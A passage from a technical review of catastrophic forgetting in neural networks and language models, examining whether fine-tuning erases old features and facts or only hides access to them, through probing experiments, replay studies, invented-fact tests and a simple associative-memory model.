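Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment and probed a ResNet one block of layers at a time. The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to 63.6%, but the accuracy of a probe on the last block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Probes on the first two blocks improved slightly. Yet the similarity between the last block's old and new activations dropped to 0.22 on a standard measure, where 1 means they match apart from rotation and scale. The activations had changed greatly but remained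 almost as useful, so a large change in a network's internal states is not by itself evidence of loss.

The gap was wider over a longer sequence. After a small ResNet trained on ten tasks of ten categories each, its accuracy on the first task had fallen from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a probe still reached 64.8%.

### Small replay buffers protect features before answers

Lanzillotta and colleagues studied how replay, which means mixing old examples into new training, affects the two kinds of forgetting. They used three image collections: CIFAR-100, with 50,000 small pictures in 100 categories; Tiny-ImageNet, with 100,000 pictures in 200 categories; and CUB200, with about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. They split each collection into ten tasks. They trained a ResNet18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They also tested two networks already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection: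 a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet50 on CUB200.

The tests covered three settings. In task-incremental learning, every task has its own head, and the tester specifies which one to use. In class-incremental learning, a single head gains new outputs with each task and classifies each picture among all the categories so far. In domain-incremental learning, the head and its labels stay the same, but the kinds of picture each label covers change.

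To test replay, the researchers stored a fixed percentage of each old task's images in a buffer and gave every task an equal share of each training batch. Even a small buffer largely preserved probe accuracy, but the network's own accuracy recovered much more slowly as the buffer grew. The gap between the two accuracies closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data, and it was much narrower in the task-incremental setting than in the other two settings. The networks pretrained on ImageNet had almost no deep forgetting, even with minimal replay. Three other replay methods produced a similar gap on CIFAR-100.

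The features were not always safe, though. In one variant, the researchers squeezed each picture's features down to ten numbers and split CIFAR-100 into four tasks. With a 5% buffer, the losses in percentage points were:

| Setting | Drop in the network's own accuracy | Drop in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 |

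A new head could have recovered about half of the performance this small network lost in the class-incremental setting, and a smaller share of what it lost in the other settings.

The comparison also favours the probe, because the researchers fitted it to all the old training pictures, while the head had only the new data and the buffer. The gap therefore measures how much better a head could do with all the old data, and someone with only the buffer might not be able to close it.

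### Why a few stored pictures leave the boundary undetermined

Lanzillotta and colleagues begin their explanation with neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a classifier trains until its error on the training pictures reaches zero. The features of the training pictures in each category contract towards their average. The category averages spread out until they are equally far apart, and the head's weights line up with them.

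A small buffer makes the contraction stronger, because the network can fit a few pictures tightly. With K categories, the stored pictures vary in only about K − 1 directions, while unstored pictures from the same categories still vary in many other directions.

The head learns its boundaries from the stored pictures. If the stored pictures don't vary in some direction, tilting a boundary in that direction doesn't change the error on them. Many boundaries therefore classify them perfectly, and training on them doesn't favor the one that suits the rest of the old pictures.

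Suppose each picture has just two features, plotted as horizontal position and height. The stored pictures of one category all sit one unit left of centre and those of the other sit one unit right, all at the same height. A vertical boundary through the centre separates them, and so does one tilted by 45 degrees. If the remaining pictures in both categories are spread evenly from five units below that height to five above, the vertical boundary classifies all of them correctly and the tilted one only 60%. Only weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights during training, would correct a tilt that the head already had.

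The researchers tested this explanation by building simple classifiers from the average and spread of each category's features. Accuracy dropped sharply when they ignored the true spread. It dropped further when they replaced the true averages with those of the stored pictures, whose features training had pushed too far outwards. With both the averages and the spread taken from the buffer, the classifier did worse than the network's own head. This supports the claim that the buffer misrepresents the old data in two ways, and suggests that correcting those distortions might achieve more than storing more pictures.

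### How an unrehearsed signal fades

Lanzillotta and colleagues tracked the average features of past and future tasks while training a network on CIFAR-100 without replay. Soon after each change of task, the averages for past tasks had almost no component left in the directions that separate the current categories, just like the averages for tasks the network had not yet learned. Whatever still distinguished the old categories lay in directions that the current task did not use.

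Once the head has lined up with the current categories, the training error no longer depends on those unused directions, so reducing it doesn't change them. Weight decay still acts on them. It shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, and the researchers derive the effect on the average features μ of an old category:

μ(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) μ(t₀)

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay strength, and t₀ is the step at which the head lined up. On the right, μ(t₀) includes only the part in the unused directions.

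If ηλ is 0.00005, the signal halves when 0.99995^(t − t₀) = 0.5, which takes ln 2 / 0.00005, or about 13,900 steps. The main CIFAR-100 experiments used a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, so ηλ was 0.00001 and the half-life was about 69,300 steps. Each task took roughly 15,600 steps, so the signal would take more than four further tasks to halve.

An access loss can therefore turn into a content loss if nobody repairs it. Soon after the new training, a developer might restore the old task by fitting a new head, but after much more training on other material, the features that head needs may be too weak to use. So a repair that would work on one model may come too late for another with an equally low score on the old task.

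The decay formula alone doesn't establish how quickly this happens, because separability also depends on how widely each category's features are spread. The researchers measure it by the squared distance between two category averages divided by the total spread of the two categories. Without replay, this ratio varies in proportion to

1 / (β / (1 − ηλ)^(2(t − t₀)) + 1)

where β is the squared size of the current categories' averages. The old categories pick up random variation of about this size in the directions that the current task uses, and it drowns out their fading signal. If β is 1 and we ignore constant factors, the ratio starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.2 after one half-life.

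Weight decay shrinks the old signal, but it also limits the growth of β, which would otherwise hide the signal sooner. Turning off weight decay may therefore fail to protect old features. It is also uncertain how much β matters in practice. β grew as new categories arrived, apparently because each new head started with smaller weights than the existing ones. When the researchers matched the initial weight sizes, β stopped growing, but forgetting and accuracy hardly changed.

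The ratio is also only a lower bound on how well a linear classifier could separate the old categories. In the unused directions, the spread of each old category shrinks at the same rate as the distance between categories, so an ideal probe could ignore all other directions, magnify what was left and separate the categories as well as before. In practice, the signal would eventually be lost, because real probes have limits on the size of their weights and computers round off very small numbers. The theory shows that old information becomes more fragile, but it doesn't predict when that information will disappear. It also describes only the late phase of training, but much of the forgetting probably begins early.

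In the theory, replay stops this decay. Lanzillotta and colleagues model the features of an old category as a mixture, in which a share π behaves like fully rehearsed data and the rest like unfamiliar data. The ratio then settles at a level proportional to π²/(1 − π)², which is above zero however small the buffer is. That level can still be very low, since the expression is only about 0.012 when π is 0.1. The guarantee depends on the mixture describing the features fairly well, which the researchers assume and then support with measurements.

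### Whether the probe learned the task by itself

Training a probe on thousands of labelled pictures teaches it the old task. The probe might then succeed more because of those labels, and features useful for pictures of any kind, than because of anything the network kept from its earlier training.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, tested this directly. They trained networks on a sequence of 19 tasks, each with five categories of photographs, and found that probes did quite well on a task even before the network had trained on it. A small drop in probe accuracy could therefore wipe out most of what the task itself had added. They measure relative forgetting as

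(accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose a probe scores 70% before the network trains on a task, 85% just afterwards and 72% later. It has lost only 13 points, but that is 87% of the 15 points that training added. By this measure, forgetting was about as severe in the features as in the output, except on the earliest tasks in the sequence.

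To explain the exception, Hess and colleagues trained further networks on the same sequence with one task left out. Unlike a network with random weights, these networks had learned every task except the omitted one, so they could serve as a baseline for it. Just after that task, probes on the network that had learned it scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher than probes on the network that had not. By the end of the sequence, the lead was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too small and uncertain to establish that anything specific to the task had survived. Nearly all of what helped the probes could have been learned from the other tasks.

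This is the most serious challenge to the early findings, because neither Ramasesh and colleagues nor Davari and colleagues compared their results with a network trained only on the second set of categories. Their probes show that the features remained useful for the first set, but not how much of that usefulness came from training on that set.

In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) instead attribute most of the lost accuracy to a mismatch between the features and the head. In their experiments, probe accuracy on a task jumped when the network trained on that task and stayed above its earlier level through several later tasks, so they argue that features learned before that task cannot fully explain the probe's success. But later tasks can also supply useful features, and comparing a network with its own past doesn't remove their contribution. The test by Hess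 and colleagues is stronger because it removes that contribution by leaving one task out. However, its result need not hold for every training method. When Hess and colleagues trained networks by Learning without Forgetting, which penalizes changes in the outputs for old tasks, some task-specific information survived.

Another approach is to fit a probe before the new training and reuse it afterwards, as Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) did in *Lost or Hidden?*. To make the new features compatible with the old probe, they fitted a linear map that converted the features of each old-task picture after the new training back into its earlier ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, but only networks trained by Learning without Forgetting recovered fully. In a ten-task sequence, the map restored somewhat less accuracy as more tasks intervened, at least for some methods. The remaining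 shortfall could mean that information was gone or that a linear map could not recover it.

The objection about teaching may still apply even though the map uses no labels, because its targets are the old network's features, which contain much of the same information as the labels. A network that never learned the task might also do well with such a map, so this test needs the same comparison with a network trained without the task.

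Testers can also give the probe very few labels. Davari and colleagues classified pictures by their distance from category averages, each computed from only five stored examples, and reached 48.0% accuracy on the first of ten tasks, compared with 20.8% for an ordinary network's own head. The two networks were trained with different objectives, so the gap does not measure recovery alone. Using few examples limits what a probe can learn from its labels, but features learned from other tasks can still improve its accuracy.

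### Information that a probe can miss

When a probe fails, the information may still be in the network. Most probes examine only the last layer, and the information may survive in an earlier one, as it did in the experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues. Probing every layer checks for this.

The information may also be in a form that a linear classifier can't use. A more flexible probe could detect it, but such a probe is also better at learning the task on its own, so comparison with the never-trained reference becomes more important. Filus and colleagues replaced their linear map with a simple nonlinear one and found no significant gain.

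Some information in the weights may not appear in the activations. Activations depend on the input, and a language model may retrieve a fact only when an earlier processing step has worked. If new training disrupts that step, the answer may not appear in any layer even though the weights that hold the fact are intact. If a reworded prompt or a held-out recovery test brings the fact back, it was still stored when the probe failed to find it. A drop in probe accuracy alone therefore cannot establish that a loss is irreversible, which is how Lanzillotta and colleagues describe deep forgetting.

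Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a test that goes beyond a linear probe. After training on the second task, they froze the lower layers, reset the upper layers to earlier weights from a saved copy, and retrained the upper layers on the first task. Retraining only the last few stages nearly restored the original accuracy. This shows that the lower layers were still usable, but not that the altered network had kept everything it needed for the first task, because the upper layers started from saved weights.

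A lower probe score can also have several causes. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on artificial data and separately tracked how well its output weights matched its features, how strong the features were and how much they overlapped. A weak feature may only need amplifying, but overlapping features are harder to tell apart.

### Separable categories and stored facts

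A probe that tells cats from deer shows that the two kinds of picture produce different activations, but not that the network still links those activations to the labels "cat" and "deer", because the probe's training data supply that link. This may not matter much for a category with thousands of pictures, since two labels are easy to relearn. It matters more for individual facts, where the question is whether the network has kept the link.

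In the birth-date example, a probe with enough weights can memorize the date for each name even if the model never learned the dates, because different names produce different activations. High accuracy on the names used to fit the probe would therefore show nothing about the model's knowledge. Fitting the probe to shuffled dates would reveal this problem, because the probe could memorize those too.

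A fairer test fits the probe on some people and evaluates it on others. The probe could predict month of birth, for example, which a random guess gets right about one time in twelve. Accuracy well above that level means the activations carry information about the month. A model that never learned the list should then be given the same test, in case the names themselves contain clues.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) came close to this design with Llama-2-7B in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*. They trained the model on multiple-choice tasks and then on random answers, which on some tasks reduced its accuracy on new questions to about chance. Linear probes still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, including on questions outside the probes' training data. But the study tested skills, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and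 a probe can learn part of a skill from its own training examples.

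## Experiments in which old facts survive a collapse in answers

Nobody can say exactly which real-world facts a language model learned, or when. A fact that seems to come back after fine-tuning may also have appeared in the new data, and one that seems lost may never have been learned properly. Researchers avoid both problems by inventing facts and deciding which ones to include in each stage of training. They choose the answers at random so that the model can't infer one fact from another.

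### One hundred thousand invented people

Zheng and colleagues based their case for spurious forgetting on 200,000 fictional people. Each has a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. Curtis Chase Emley, for example, was born on May 28, 1952 in Elk Grove, California, and works for HP in Palo Alto. The researchers drew these details at random from fixed lists, except that the employer determines the city of work. There are 67,200 possible birthdays and 100 possible majors, so guesses are rarely correct.

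They started from a network with random weights and trained it on short biographies of 100,000 of the people. They then trained it to answer questions about 50,000 of those people, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" This stage, Task 0, taught the question format but no new facts. Task 1 used the same kinds of question about 20,000 people who had not appeared in the model's training data, so it had to learn new facts as well.

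Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 updates of Task 1. Each update used 48 questions, so by then the model had seen at most 7,200 of the 120,000 questions about the new people, or 6%.

To find out what remained, the researchers saved copies of the model throughout training. They retrained each copy for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 updates of Task 1 got nearly all the held-out questions right, and a copy from the end of Task 1, after 62,500 updates, got 96% right. Llama-2-7B-Chat similarly lost its refusals and quickly regained them.

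The graph of these results shows the fall in the average probability that the model gave to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the right answer. It shows the recovery in exact matches, the share of answers that were right in full. These two measures can differ a good deal. Of the 300 universities, 115 have names that begin with "University of", so a model can predict the first token without knowing which university is meant. A model can also give the right token a probability of only 30% and still rank it first. The 10% at step 150 is therefore an average probability, not the share of questions that the model would have answered correctly.

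However, this mismatch doesn't explain the result. Exact-match accuracy was 11% at the end of Task 1, and retraining raised it to 96%. If the original score was 100%, retraining recovered 85 of the 89 lost points, so about 95% of the loss was access loss. This estimate assumes that the same retraining would barely raise the score of a model that had never read the biographies, which is reasonable when the answers are so hard to guess.

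The size of the reminder is a more serious limitation. Half of Task 0 is about 150,000 questions, so one pass at 48 questions per update takes about 3,100 updates, roughly twenty times as many as the collapse took. The held-out answers must still have been in the weights, because the retraining questions didn't contain them. But the experiment doesn't show that a small update would have recovered them, and 3,100 updates could have repaired much more than the question format.

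The collapse also depended on how much the model had to learn. The model forgot little when each new task covered 20 or 200 people, but forgetting was pronounced with 2,000. The collapse occurred over a sequence of five tasks, with questions that asked for two facts at once, and with different optimizers and learning rates. Lower learning rates only delayed it. When the researchers cut the rate to a tenth, it came after about 1,000 updates instead of about 200. An unstable start to fine-tuning is therefore an unlikely cause.

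### What the early updates changed

Zheng and colleagues compared how different stages of training changed the weights. For each weight matrix, they found the directions that accounted for 99% of the variation in its change during one stage. They measured the average angle between those directions and the space that another stage's changes covered. An angle near zero means that both stages changed the matrix along the same directions, while one near 90 degrees means the directions were unrelated.

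The first 150 updates of Task 1 changed the model's weights along much the same directions as training on Task 0 had. Later updates followed very different directions, especially in the bottom layers, which are nearest the input. The researchers conclude that the early updates undid the model's task alignment, its ability to apply stored facts to the questions. In their view, the later updates taught the model the new facts along with a new alignment that didn't suit the old questions.

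The angles alone can't show that anything was undone, because two changes along the same line are at zero degrees whether they point in the same direction or in opposite directions. The researchers also mapped how the error on each task varied around the training path. At the start of Task 1, the direction that reduced the error on the new task increased the error on the old one, which fits their account better.

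Even so, the early updates did not simply reverse Task 0. When the researchers ran the start of Task 1 ten times, the early updates had an average cosine similarity of only 0.4, where 1 means identical directions. They then blocked the average direction and trained again, but accuracy on Task 0 still ended no higher than 13%.

They also offer a theoretical reason why a large change in the features need not destroy knowledge. In a simplified linear layer with inputs X and weights W, the outputs are Y = WX, and an update ΔW shifts them by ΔWX. If WᵀΔW = 0, then

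YᵀΔY = XᵀWᵀΔWX = 0

so the shift is at right angles to all the original outputs. Such a shift adds something to the old features without cancelling them, and reversing it would restore them.

The timing fits this theory poorly. The updates most nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones came after step 150, when accuracy had already collapsed. During the collapse, the weights were changing along directions that Task 0 had used. The theory may help explain why the old answers stayed inaccessible, but it doesn't explain why they disappeared so quickly.

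### Freezing the bottom layers

Because the bottom layers seemed so important to alignment, Zheng and colleagues tried keeping them fixed during Task 1, along with the input embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers. They compared this with several established methods. In each of the runs below, accuracy on Task 1 was above 99%:

| Safeguard during Task 1 | Final accuracy on Task 0 |
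|---|---|
| None | 11.2% |
| Blocking the early update direction | 13.3% |
| Penalizing changes to weights that seemed important for Task 0 | 13.5% |
| Replaying old questions that the model generated itself | 18.9% |
| Subtracting part of the weight change from Task 1 | 22.6% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% |
| Replaying a stored 20% of the old data | 76.9% |

Freezing the bottom layers did far better than the other methods that store no old data. But it gained only 33 points, compared with the 85 recovered by retraining at the end of Task 1, so more than 60% of the recoverable accuracy was missing. If the bottom layers alone had held the alignment, freezing them should have protected nearly all of it. Either the upper layers also held much of it, or they changed more once the bottom layers were frozen.

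The right number of layers to freeze also varies. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned eight different tasks in sequence, freezing three layers raised its average score from 47.4% to 53.2%. When the same model learned batches of edited facts, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing three lowered it to 56.3%, apparently because the model had too little freedom to learn.

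The term "task alignment" is a weak point because Zheng and colleagues have no direct measure of it. In practice, it covers whatever went wrong when the knowledge survived. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) uses "alignment" differently, to mean the link between the internal representations and the output layer, which breaks in the first few tokens of an answer. On this view, freezing the bottom layers helps because it protects the representations and leaves the alignment free to adapt. Zheng and colleagues hold almost the opposite view, that freezing protects an alignment located in the bottom layers. Both views predict that freezing will help, so we can't tell which is right from the fact that it does. Palit and colleagues suggest a more measurable candidate, a shift of all the old representations in one direction.

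### Twenty facts, one at a time

Task 1 introduced thousands of facts together, so it is hard to see how any one of them affected the old ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, instead wrote twenty invented facts into the open model Qwen3-4B, training a small adapter for each and merging it into the weights before starting the next. Most of the facts contradict common knowledge, such as the claim that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C.

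The experiment compared two kinds of training data. Repeated-statement training repeated the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied-example training used 24 different texts that reworded the fact, asked about it, gave one of its consequences or contrasted it with what people would normally expect.

The test questions were new to the model. Some required it to state the fact, and others to use it, for example to say whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted a correct statement of the fact. Right after a single write, repeated statements often left the model able to state a fact that it couldn't use. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points above strict ones with repeated statements, compared with 3 to 4 points with varied examples.

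After all twenty writes, the researchers tested the first nineteen facts again. Strict accuracy was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. They also tried distillation, which trains the model to imitate a copy that has the fact in its prompt. With the prompts from the varied examples, distillation retained between 13% and 31%, and it retained more when the model trained on answers it had generated itself.

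A further experiment separated the training of the old fact from the training that followed. The researchers wrote one fact, then ten later facts, and tested the first. They did this for 24 different first facts, with three random seeds:

| How the first fact was taught | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
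| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the later facts with varied examples instead of repetition raised retention by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Changing how the model learned the first fact made no clear difference. When the later training was varied, facts learned by repetition survived about as well as the others, so weak storage is unlikely to explain the poor retention, and the damage came from training on the later facts.

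The reason repeated statements do more damage is less certain. Training on one sentence for 24 steps moves the weights further overall than training on 24 different texts, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. Varied examples may protect old facts partly because they produce smaller updates. Comparing the two kinds of data with updates of equal size would show whether variety itself also protects them.

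The researchers also tested whether successive updates were interfering because they used the same directions. They added a penalty that pushed each new adapter to respond to different input directions from the earlier ones. The penalty reduced average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap. Strict accuracy on questions that required using or combining the old facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. With three runs, that difference is too small to establish a benefit.

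This null result is limited because the adapters hardly overlapped to begin with, so the penalty had very little to remove. It might still help where the overlap is larger. But half or more of the answers were wrong even though the updates were almost completely separate, so something other than this kind of overlap must have caused most of the forgetting.

### What a surviving log-probability can establish

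O'Neill and colleagues then looked for traces of the facts that had failed completely. Across three runs with repeated statements, there were 54 cases in which the model answered every question about an earlier fact wrongly under strict grading. For each, they tracked L, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a standard sentence stating the fact. The share of the original gain that remained was

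Retained share = (L_now − L_original) / (L_written − L_original)

where L_original is the value before any training on invented facts and L_written the value just after the model learned this one. The median was 69%. Varied examples produced only three complete failures, too few for a useful comparison.

Of 327 wrong answers about the failed facts, 225 contained material from a fact that the model had learned later. The paper's main text describes this as the newest fact, but the detailed count includes any later one. It looks as if newer sentences compete with the older one and replace it in the answer while it is still partly stored.

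The 69% is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a large retained share can accompany a very large fall in probability. Suppose the sentence had a log-probability of −60 in the original model, −10 just after the write and −25.5 at the end. The retained share is then 34.5/50, or 69%. The sentence is still far more probable than it was in the original model, but about five million times less probable than it was just after the write.

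The measure also covers the whole sentence, including words that don't state the fact. A model that has seen the name Zorvathine will predict its later syllables more easily, and training on a series of short statements about invented things may raise the probability of any such statement. So the model could in principle lose the melting behaviour and keep much of the gain in probability. To isolate the fact, a tester could compare the true sentence with a false one that differs only in the answer, such as one in which the metal hardens. Zhou's fact-by-fact measurements of savings guard against the same problem by comparing the right answer only with other valid ones.

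*Inside-Out* (2025) sets a stricter standard, counting a model as fully knowing a fact only if the model ranks correct answers above every incorrect candidate. Some answers met this standard even though the model never produced them in 1,000 attempts. If the facts that failed in the twenty-fact experiment passed such a test, that would be much stronger evidence of access loss than a residual log-probability.

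Another test gives the model the first token of the answer and checks whether it can finish. Because this reveals part of the answer, it needs a control. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) compares the correct first token with incorrect ones that begin answers of the same type and were equally probable beforehand. If only the correct token helped, that would suggest the model retains the particular fact and isn't just benefiting from a hint.

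General damage to the model is a further complication. After twenty writes with varied examples, the model's average score on 100 unrelated test items fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. But when the researchers put each written fact back into the prompt, strict accuracy on questions that required using or combining facts was 77.4%, compared with about 46% without the facts in the prompt. Most of the unaided failures were therefore not failures of reasoning. However, this check comes from the varied-example runs, while nearly all the complete failures came from the repeated-statement runs, where the general damage may have been different.

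O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for lost access is indirect and that they did not show the forgotten facts to be recoverable. Their results establish that some effect of the original training outlasted the correct answers, but not whether that effect was enough to identify the answers. Retraining on some of the old facts while testing the others would check this more directly.

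### Recovery with the weights unchanged

Changing only the prompt avoids the doubts that retraining leaves, as long as the prompt doesn't give the answer away.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed an explanation for why this can work. A language model has to infer the task from the prompt, and fine-tuning biases that inference towards the tasks in the new data, so the model may apply a new skill where an old one is needed. They tested this explanation with "conjugate prompting", which rewrites a request to look less like the fine-tuning data but still require the same ability.

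In a simplified synthetic setting, this recovered some of the abilities the model had before fine-tuning. For large language models, the researchers translated the prompts, since most fine-tuning data is in English. Translation restored some of the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had weakened. The recovery was partial and involved skills rather than individual facts, but no weights had changed, so fine-tuning could not have erased the abilities that came back.

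*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports much fuller recovery in models that had learned a series of language tasks. One model that had recently learned to sort questions by topic replied "Health and Wellness" when asked whether one sentence followed from another. It gave the correct reply, "entailment", when the researchers added a meaningless string of characters to the instruction. For each task, they sampled 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training but not after it. Adding strings of this kind restored about 90% or more of the correct answers.

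That figure probably overstates what the models had kept. An automated search adjusted a separate string for each question until the model was likely to produce either the right answer or the opening of a correct explanation. The string may mean nothing to a person, but the search used the answer to find it. When a task has only two or three possible labels, a suitable string might push a model towards any of them. Running the same search for wrong answers, or on a model that never learned the task, would show how much of the recovery came from the search.

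In a simpler test, Sun and colleagues gave the models the opening words of a correct explanation. Given the first fifth, which revealed little about the answer, the larger models recovered part of their lost performance. Full recovery took more of the explanation, such as 30% to 40% for Llama-2-13B on two of the tasks, and that much text could be supplying some of the reasoning.

Models also fail to recall stored facts without being fine-tuned on anything new. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts it tested but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. Letting the models reason before answering cut the failures to 11% or 12%. Failure to recall a stored fact therefore doesn't by itself show that later training caused the failure, and testers need to know whether the model could recall the fact before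 that training.

The format of the test can matter as much as the training. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B repeatedly on 100 facts in a plain question-and-answer layout. The model got 78% of reworded questions right in that layout. With the same weights, it got only 30% right when the questions went through its chat template, the standard markup that separates a user's message from the reply. With the facts in the prompt, the model got 80% right through the chat template, so the template didn't prevent it from answering such questions.

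The 48-point gap is a very clear case of access loss, because both tests used the same weights. It is not forgetting, because the facts had never been available through the chat template. But someone who tested a model in one format before fine-tuning and in another afterwards could easily mistake such a gap for forgetting.

Saka also found a similar effect on a skill. After Saka wrote 30 facts into Qwen3-4B, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 86.5% to 48.5% under strict marking. In 94 of 200 replies, the model left out the marker that the grader used to find the final answer. Under more lenient marking, the score fell 14 points, from 86% to 72%, so about 24 of the 38 lost points came from how the model presented its answers, not from its mathematics.

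## How a shared shift hides facts and slow drift erodes them

The loss of "task alignment" that Zheng and colleagues described may be a measurable shift. According to Palit and colleagues, training on new facts moves the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. This common shift hides the old facts but preserves the differences between them. Each old fact's representation also drifts slowly on its own, and this drift causes the lasting damage.

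### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on biographies of 4,000 fictional people until it recalled every fact. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers randomly split each attribute's possible values into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had values from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B had values from the second. They then fine-tuned the network on 500 new people without replaying any old facts.

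When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the new answers came only from B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A fell sharply, partly recovered and then declined again. In one version of the network, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, returned to 93% and later declined to 75%. In a simpler version that had only attention layers, which pass information between words, recall of A fell to 12%.

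The recovery is good evidence of access loss. The network was never trained on the facts of A again, and the facts about new people were chosen at random, so they contain no information about where anyone in A was born. The answers that came back must therefore have been in the weights all along. Zheng and colleagues had to retrain their model on old questions, but here training on the new people alone restored the answers.

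### A memory small enough to analyse

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that stores key-value pairs, where the key stands for a fact's subject and the value for its answer. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) supports this simplification by showing that shallow Transformers can combine such memories to store facts at close to the best possible capacity.

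The key of fact i is

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

where μ is a direction that all keys share, e_i is a random direction specific to the fact, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In a language model, the shared part might come from the wording of a question about hometowns, and the specific part from the person's name.

The network processes a key in three steps:

h_i = W₁k_i

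x_i = √d h_i / ‖h_i‖

p_i = softmax(W₂x_i)

The first set of weights, W₁, turns the key into a hidden state h_i, a list of d numbers. Normalization then rescales every hidden state to the same length, √d, without changing its direction. The readout, W₂, gives each possible answer a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

In the main simulations, d was 128 and α was 0.5. The 32 possible answers were split into two halves, and A, B and the new group had 128 facts each. Recall of A fell to 17%, then rose back to 55% after about 1,000 steps.

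### Why all the old facts move together

Let δ_b be the gradient of the error on new fact b, meaning the direction in which moving its hidden state would increase the error fastest. Gradient descent moves the state the opposite way by changing W₁. With n_B new facts, and a dot for the rate of change, the weights change by

Ẇ₁ = −(1/n_B) Σ_b δ_b k_bᵀ

The hidden state of an old fact a is W₁k_a. Its key is fixed, so the state changes only because W₁ does:

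ḣ_a = −(1/n_B) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b

Each new fact therefore pushes on each old one in proportion to the overlap between their keys, k_b · k_a. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so almost all of the overlap comes from the shared part, and it is close to α for every pair. In the main simulations, the overlap would be 0.5 with a typical deviation of only about 0.08. Replacing it with α gives

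ḣ_a = −α δ̄_B

where δ̄_B is the average of the δ_b. Nothing on the right depends on which old fact a is, so all the old states move in the same direction at the same speed. This approximation stayed within 16% of the true updates until the end of the collapse.

The average is large only if the errors on different new facts don't cancel. At the start of fine-tuning, the network spreads its predictions for the new subjects over both halves of the answers, but all the right answers are in one half. Every error therefore includes a push towards that half, and these pushes add up. The right answer within the half varies from fact to fact, so the pushes towards individual answers mostly cancel.

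The common push also acts faster than the network learns individual facts. The error on a single new fact enters its own hidden state with a weight of 1/n_B, or 1/128 here, while the part shared by all the errors enters every state with a weight of α, or 1/2. The network therefore learns which half the new answers are in well before it learns the answers themselves, and in the meantime its performance on the old facts of A drops.

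### An invented example

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, x and y, and there are three possible birthplaces. Boston and Denver are old answers, and Lisbon is a new one. The readout gives Boston a score of x − y, Denver a score of −x − y and Lisbon a score of y. New training then adds the vector (0, 3) to everyone's state:

| Person | State before | Scores before (Boston, Denver, Lisbon) | Scores after | Answer before | Answer after |
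|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, −1) | 3, −1, −1 | 0, −4, 2 | Boston | Lisbon |
| Ben | (−2, −1) | −1, 3, −1 | −4, 0, 2 | Denver | Lisbon |
| Cara | (1, −1) | 2, 0, −1 | −1, −3, 2 | Boston | Lisbon |
| Dana | (−5, −1) | −4, 6, −1 | −7, 3, 2 | Denver | Denver |

Three of the four answers are now wrong, but Boston still scores 4 points higher than Denver for Ann, as before. Subtracting (0, 3) restores all the answers. Because the vector is the same for everyone, it contains no information about who was born where and can't supply a missing answer.

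Suppose that drift has also moved Cara's first number from 1 to −0.5 and Ben's from −2 to 0.5. Subtracting the common shift leaves them at (−0.5, −1) and (0.5, −1), so the network now places Cara in Denver and Ben in Boston. The network chooses Boston over Denver only when the first number is positive. To correct both answers, Cara's first number has to rise and Ben's has to fall, and adding the same vector to everyone can't do both.

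The example leaves out normalization, which would multiply all of a person's scores by the same positive number. This would change how confident the network is but not which city comes first. The change in confidence would affect the error, which determines what training does next.

### How normalization enlarges the shift and then withdraws it

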